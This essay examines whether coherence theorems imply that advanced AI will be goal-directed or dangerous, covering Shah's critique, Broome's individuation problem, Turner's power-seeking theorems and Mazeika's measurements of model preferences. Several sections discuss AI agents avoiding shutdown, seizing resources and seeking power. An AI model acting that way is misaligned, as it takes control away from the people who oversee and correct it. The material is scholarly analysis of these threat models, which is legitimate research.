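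The flaw matters because it brings back the danger the example was meant to exclude. Another reader had worried that a twitching robot might seize resources to keep itself twitching. An agent that tried to maximize the sum of the scores would have a reason to do so. Shah answered that his robot is not trying to maximize anything. If it breaks down, the function that describes it assigns 1 to its breaking at that moment. The repaired function allows this, since a history that ends early can have the highest utility.

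In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which Shah cites, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had used the construction to show that a suitable reward function could exist for AI systems trained on rewards learned from human feedback. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, one can reward the system every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H, and the best policy will then stay within H. They warn that a real reward model may be unable to represent this function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

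### Why this is Broome's argument

A whole history is the most detailed description of an outcome that this framework allows. It contains every offer the agent received and everything it did in reply, so Maurice's staying home after being offered Rome and his staying home after being offered mountaineering belong to different histories. A history therefore includes more than the tags in the general proof of emptiness, which recorded only the rejected alternative.

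The taxi passenger is also no longer inconsistent. "In Berkeley after a $150 round trip" and "in Berkeley, having never left" are different histories, and an agent may prefer the first, as people on sightseeing tours do. Shah agreed with a commenter who pointed out that all the standard examples of circular preferences are no longer circular once outcomes are histories.

A later comment under the post, apparently by Shah, says that Dreier's 1996 paper *Rational preference* contains essentially all of the post's technical content. Dreier notes that circular choices cannot prove that someone's preferences are intransitive, because an option offered twice is offered at different times and alongside different alternatives, so it may count as two options. The comment equates this fine individuation with the move from momentary states of the world to histories. It also quotes Dreier's warning that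 "maximize expected utility" is misleading advice. Someone who breaks the axioms has no utility function to maximize, and someone who obeys them, as the twitching robot does, is already maximizing one.

But Shah and Broome drew different conclusions. Broome thought that rationality does constrain choices, so he needed a way to limit how outcomes can be redescribed. Shah didn't need to provide a limit, because if the theorems are empty without one, anyone who uses them to predict dangerous AI must supply and defend it.

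### Histories and world states

The VNM theorem assumes a set of outcomes but doesn't specify what they are. They could be histories or world states (snapshots of the world at one moment). Shah finds the theorem "not very interesting" when the outcomes are histories and potentially more interesting when they are world states.

After moving left, right, right and left, the robot's arm is back in the middle, as it would be after any of the six sequences with two moves each way. A utility function that depends only on the arm's final position therefore cannot rank the robot's sequence above the other five. If the state also includes the battery's charge and the agent prefers a full battery, the robot made a mistake by twitching instead of keeping still.

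But states leave out things that people care about. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. The state at the last note does not determine whether the musician got what they wanted. More importantly for his argument, Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be defined over states.

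States can also be too fine-grained. A complete snapshot includes the taxi receipts and the passenger's memories, so the state after the round trip differs from the state before it, and an agent could prefer the later one. Shah therefore doubts that world states would rescue the argument unless they are very coarse and record only features that humans care about. Deciding which features those are is Broome's difficulty again.

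In a follow-up comment, Shah explained why he never expected the theorem to yield a conclusion about danger. He regards it as a way to describe choices compactly. Describing arbitrary choices among 1,000 outcomes requires a separate entry for each of the 499,500 pairs, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 1,000 outcomes is enough. The theorem does the same for gambles, where 1,000 numbers, whose values it does not restrict, determine the choice between any two of infinitely many gambles.

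He also asks us to imagine a deterministic world in which an AI can predict everything. The arguments for AI risk should work there too, but such a world has no gambles, so transitivity is almost the only axiom left. It would be strange if transitivity alone implied that an AI will take over the world.

Shah applies the same reasoning to the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. A function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest would be slightly wrong if it assigned 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, but the resulting harm would be only a stubbed toe. The fear is justified when the error concerns a goal, such as whether people's experiences should reflect reality.

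Shah makes an exception for an AI that contains an explicit utility function and calculates with it. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, and he expects that simple functions would usually produce goal-directed behaviour. This exception depends on how the AI works inside, which we can't infer from the consistency of its behaviour.

### What Yudkowsky claimed

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, agreed in a review that the VNM theorem does not imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever thought so. She read him as claiming that *if* an agent has goals, it must maximize expected utility, so expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model for such agents. She concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions under which to study them. She was also sceptical of what she took to be Shah's larger plan, to make AI safe by building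 systems without goals, because she thought protecting against dangerous AI would itself require long-term planning. Shah replied that he no longer held that view, if he ever had.

Yudkowsky's texts mostly support her. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* discusses a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. He must behave as if each life had a consistent price in dollars, because otherwise he could save more lives by moving money around. Yudkowsky stresses that the argument does not prove that Robert must want to save lives. It assumes that he does and shows that pursuing this goal well requires consistency.

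Shah at one point took Yudkowsky to mean that intelligence alone makes an agent an expected utility maximizer. Wei Dai objected in the discussion that Yudkowsky had explicitly denied this. Arbital lists exceptions, such as a system made powerful by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of computing power and then prevented from improving itself. Elsewhere Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival would have been under strong and general pressure to optimize. Shah became less sure of his reading, though he said he did not understand what "optimized" was supposed to add to "intelligent".

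A year after the post, Shah wrote that it hardly mattered whether Yudkowsky had made the stronger claim, since readers came away with it, as he once had. He had deliberately ignored the intended argument to show that it rests on intuitions about what AI systems will want, not on a theorem. This is a fair defence of the post as a correction of readers, but it does not show that Yudkowsky made the mistake. A commenter later objected that training would weed out preferences for going in circles, but this adds a premise about how people build AI.

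### Theorems about waste

A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay complained that critics had the wrong theorem in mind. The essay never mentions VNM, and Yudkowsky writes that the real argument is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. VNM takes probabilities as given, while Wald's theorem and similar results derive them. The reviewer summarizes these results as the claim that a system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or wastes resources. That claim would not be empty, since plenty of systems waste resources.

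Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. No exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange she got but accepted only 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she gave up.

Shah answered that such theorems do have content if one assumes that there are resources and that the agent doesn't care how it uses them. Alice has wasted apples only if she doesn't value trading for its own sake. He was about 98% confident that no particular theorem would change his objection. The reviewer thought the assumption was easy to satisfy, since even a bacterium has to use limited energy efficiently. Shah agreed that the resources are often obvious when we study a particular system, but the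 argument he was attacking included no details about the AI except that it would be intelligent.

Choosing VNM was also defensible, since Arbital names it as the start of the literature on such rules. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) goes further and denies that any theorem shows that agents must either be representable as expected utility maximizers or be liable to pursue dominated strategies.

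Yudkowsky had faced the problem of redescription himself when he built a money pump from a version of Allais's choices. A coin toss decides whether the player gets to play, and if she does, she can take either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million. Someone with Allais's preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch to the riskier gamble, and another penny to switch back if she wins the toss.

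Such a person might reply that she values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky concedes that this "may just be a fact about what you value", but says it is unwise to put a minute of comfort first when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. He may be right, but he is now judging what is worth caring about, as Broome had argued a defender of consistency would have to do.

### Choices in hypothetical situations

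The same reviewer also objected that it is easy to invent a utility function that ranks the one history an agent lives through highest, but harder to invent one that also fits what the agent would have done in other situations. We can often find that out, especially with software. Shah granted that maximizing expected utility is not an empty description when we have this information. He was prepared to change his title to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk, but he did not think the substance would change, because someone who knows only that a future AI will be intelligent does not know what it would do in other situations.

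He may have conceded too much. A policy covers what the agent would do after every possible history, including those that never occur, and the repaired construction fits any policy. To catch the agent in an inconsistency, one would have to learn that it prefers one whole history to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But any actual offer to the agent becomes part of the history, so the agent is no longer choosing between the original histories. In Broome's terms, these rankings are not practical preferences.

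## What has to be added before coherence predicts anything about AI, 2019 to 2026

Shah's critics mostly accepted that every behaviour fits some utility function. But they argued that we can ignore functions like the twitching robot's, and each proposed an assumption that would exclude such functions. Like Broome's justifiers, these assumptions limit which differences between outcomes count.

In February 2019, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo showed how many restrictions the coherence argument would need. He agreed that preferences over histories rule out no behavior, and found that preferences over world states rule out little more. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent, and so can an agent with strange enough beliefs. Someone who leaves a $100 note on the pavement is maximizing expected utility if she firmly believes it is poisoned.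 To get a prediction, we would have to sort states by the features that humans find important, require reasonable beliefs, and assume that the agent is not indifferent too often. Ngo thought the theorems no longer supported the conclusion once these assumptions were added, because the mathematics doesn't define "reasonable" or "important".

A commenter suggested a more principled way to sort outcomes. Two histories would count as the same outcome unless some optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to care about the difference. No such process cares whether a robot twitches left or right at a given moment, so all its possible sequences of twitches are one outcome, and no utility function can favour the sequence that actually occurs. This resembles Broome's principle of individuation, but it depends on what optimizers in fact care about, so it needs no theory of what is good.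 Ngo replied that the proposal relies on knowing which goals to expect, and that coherence adds little for someone who already knows this.

### Simplicity

David Krueger, who had found the flaw in Shah's construction, thought much of the argument would still hold given physical limits. An arbitrary policy has to list an action for every possible history. Even if the agent receives only one of two observations at each step, there are 2^300 histories of 300 steps, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. No machine could store that list, so any real AI must follow some shorter rule. Shah agreed with the broader point, but replied that one could still build the twitching robot. A limit on size therefore doesn't exclude simple, pointless policies. Another example in his post is an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A.

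Ronny Fernandez applied simplicity to our predictions instead. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, published in December 2019, Fernandez calls a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. The best way can be the one that takes the least work. To guess a chess program's next move, it is easier to ask what would win than to work through the code by hand. The best way can also be the shortest program that makes the predictions. A program that predicts the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the whole world and then looks for the action with the highest utility. The longer program is no more accurate, so the robot is not goal-directed.

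Shah answered that this can't be an argument for AI risk, because it would apply to laptops too. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if they had goals, and that may be the best model these relatives have, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. This objection works against the version based on ease of prediction, because ease depends on who is predicting. It is less clear that it works against the version based on short programs, since the shortest program that predicts a laptop probably resembles the laptop's own software. Another reader raised a problem for both versions. To apply the definition to a future AI, we would have to work out how the AI would behave and compare that with what various maximizers would do. If we could do that, we could check directly whether the AI would deceive us.

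### Typicality

Alex Turner took a statistical approach. Even if every behaviour maximizes some utility function, most utility functions might favour the same kinds of behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which Shah co-authored, proved theorems of this kind.

Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and then presses one of three buttons. In the left room, all three buttons lead to the same end state. In the right room, each button leads to a different one. There are four end states in total, and the agent cares only about which one it reaches. If we assign four different utilities at random, each end state is equally likely to get the highest, so going right is best with probability 3/4. Even without assuming that the utilities are random, going right is best in 18 of the 24 ways to assign any four different utilities to the end states.

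The theorems generalize this way of counting. Suppose one action leaves open at least the same futures as a second action, ignoring the names of the states. Then, under some conditions on the environment, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. Models of an environment often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so in those models most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

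Turner and colleagues call this behaviour power-seeking. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the left room has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the right room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

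Now suppose the agent also cares about which button it pressed. There are then six possible histories, three in each room, and the best is on the right with probability 1/2. The rooms and the buttons haven't changed, but going right no longer has an advantage because we have divided the left room's single outcome into three.

Turner reached the same conclusion in 2021. In one of his examples, an agent sees a picture of four pixels and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, the picture freezes for good. Over ten steps, freezing the picture leaves only one possible sequence of observations, whereas flipping the second pixel first leaves 4^9, or 262,144. Keeping control is therefore better under almost all utility functions over sequences of observations. But an agent with a frozen picture can still choose among 262,144 sequences of actions that have no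 effect, so if the utility function also covers actions, neither first move has an advantage. Turner expects optimal behaviour in that case to look like random twitching.

Turner also connected this result to the VNM theorem. Every consistent set of preferences corresponds to a utility function, so the same counts apply to preferences. An agent's consistency is therefore some evidence that it will keep its options open if its preferences are over end states or observations, but no evidence if they are over histories that include its actions. He points out that a utility function over actions and observations can be turned into one over observations alone by including the agent's last action in its next observation. If the agent's screen showed a log of its own actions, the advantage of keeping control would disappear, even though the agent's abilities would be the same.

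Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the result doesn't require the agent to choose optimally. It holds for any way of making decisions that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, and for many others. But the proof still relies on counting outcomes.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. In the example with two rooms, suppose we replace the left room's end state with nine that differ only in the number of sheep, each with its own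 button. Going right would then be best with probability 3/12, or 1/4.

Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then designers could make agents harmless by adding Dreamland to their options. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally because it would see that they are much alike. Thorstad sympathizes with that reply, but points out that making it means giving up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. The reply also requires agents to be nearly indifferent between similar outcomes, which is much like Broome's requirement.

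Thorstad also doubts that rearranged values tell us much about an actual agent. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange a decent person's values over these four outcomes favour a crime, but it does not follow that the person only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. Neither upbringing nor training distributes values at random. Turner now warns readers of his earlier posts that rewards do not specify an AI's goals, but only change the AI during training. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, still finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks that it may not help much with prediction.

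### Pressure

Katja Grace's 2021 argument also uses probability, but it is about how agents change. Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. If those preferences and beliefs conflict, the agent and its makers have a reason to correct them, and more coherent competitors may have an advantage over the agent.

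One of Grace's examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and later saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. The user now pays $6 for less access than they first had for $5. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Or it may want the user to have gym access and money, but weigh them differently in each comparison, in which case it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other cannot agree on where to drive. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second is likely to move once the couple stops disagreeing.

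Grace expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes demands fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for the exact sequence of trades it has made. It will then want roughly the same things as before and waste less in getting them. But she says we don't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

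The argument also depends on how the agent divides outcomes. Grace grants that an agent which values each red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because its preferences are consistent, but pressure can still come from its owner. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together have done worse than you could have. The owner's way of dividing outcomes then sets a limit that the agent's own preferences don't.

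Shah replied that he had been attacking a different step. He agreed that the argument makes sense for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but he denied that an agent must care about anything just because it is intelligent. He thought it was at best questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about things. Grace suggested distinguishing between weakly and strongly having goals, and they agreed that coherence might move an agent from weakly to strongly having goals, but not from having no goals to weakly having them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary Grace wrote after the exchange, includes this qualification. She also suggested that Shah replace "imply" in his title with "entail", because in ordinary English "imply" can mean "make likely". His post is now called *Coherence arguments do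 not entail goal-directed behavior*.

Ngo's objection is harder to meet. Grace needs preferences that are distinct from behaviour, but she describes a preference as a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes, so an observer could again attribute odd preferences to the agent. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of characters in computer games. Health points are related to health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a surgeon designing an artificial liver should not try to maximize them. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theorem which gave doctors a workable measure of health points would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but not that it would explain how a liver works. Grace's example of the couples shows that inner conflict can be real even when behaviour doesn't reveal it, but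 applying her argument to an AI would require some way to find such conflicts inside it.

Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that agents can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. His argument relies on agents that cannot rank some pairs of options. Such an agent can escape money pumps by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down.

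### Training

Yudkowsky has since replied to Shah in a comment under the post, saying that Shah's objection misses how the argument works. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If an AI falls for a money pump and pays a penny for each trade, he argues, reinforcement learning will penalize this in almost any environment that scores later results. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories with circular trades, but training would "crush out" such preferences. Yudkowsky cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that real AIs are coherent enough to carry out a plan.

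A commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is a reason to think that the AI cares about results, and the second is the claim that a very capable AI that cares about results will behave dangerously. Training may well supply the first part, and the commenter expects future AIs to care almost exclusively about results, but that is a prediction about what developers will do and does not follow from coherence. Another reader objected that "coherence arguments" is the best available name for a wide family of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's. The commenter answered that people had always used the term for the claim that effective agents act like utility maximizers, not for predictions about how developers will train AI. The dispute is partly about words, but both sides now rely on a premise about training.

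The premise works because whoever designs the scoring decides what the outcomes are. If the score is the money left at the end, two histories that end with the same amount are the same outcome for training, however many trades they contain. Circular trades that cost a penny lower the score, but free ones don't, so training doesn't directly discourage a preference for free ones. If the designer also scores how the AI worked, more of the history counts as part of the outcome. The amount and kind of coherence to expect therefore depend on the scoring.

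The commenter's example is a class of teenagers who trade pretend shares. They all want prices to match their favourite funny numbers, and none of them wants to end up with the most pretend money, so the market will be full of obvious opportunities for profit that nobody takes. Someone replied that these students would quickly run out of money and leave the market to more coherent traders. That is plausible if some of the traders want money and those who run out have to stop trading. Both conditions are facts about the particular market, much like the facts about training that Yudkowsky needs.

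### Measured preferences

Researchers can also ask existing AIs what they prefer. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), where they had language models choose between pairs of outcomes. They fitted the answers to a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each option as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing X over Y is then

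P(X over Y) = Φ((μX − μY) / √(σX² + σY²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 1/2, the model should choose the better option about 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it should choose each option half the time. In the study, the variances were smaller for larger models, so the answers of larger models fit a single ranking more closely.

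Critics pointed out that in several cases the order of the answer options affected a model's choice more than the options themselves did. The researchers had allowed for this by presenting the options in different orders and combining the answers. One critic still concluded that the preferences were weak at best. Mazeika replied that some models express indifference by always choosing the option in the same position, and the researchers added an appendix explaining this.

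Combining the orders is a choice about individuation. Imagine a model that always takes whichever option comes first. If we count "X, listed first" and "X, listed second" as one outcome, the model chooses X half the time, and the formula gives X and Y the same utility. If we count them as two, the model consistently prefers whatever comes first, just as Maurice's preferences were consistent once we distinguished two ways of staying home. Mazeika and colleagues' choice is sensible, since it is hard to see why an answer's position should matter to anyone who cares about what the answer describes. But they have to judge what the model should be indifferent to before they can test whether its preferences are consistent.

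A standard test for indifference could help check Mazeika's explanation. Someone who is indifferent between X and Y will prefer X as soon as it gets slightly better. If X is a gift of $10, researchers could raise it to $11 and ask again in both orders. A model that was indifferent should now choose X whether it comes first or second. If the model still takes whichever option comes first, it was not simply indifferent. It may be unable to compare the two options, or position may affect its choices in a way that combining the orders has hidden.
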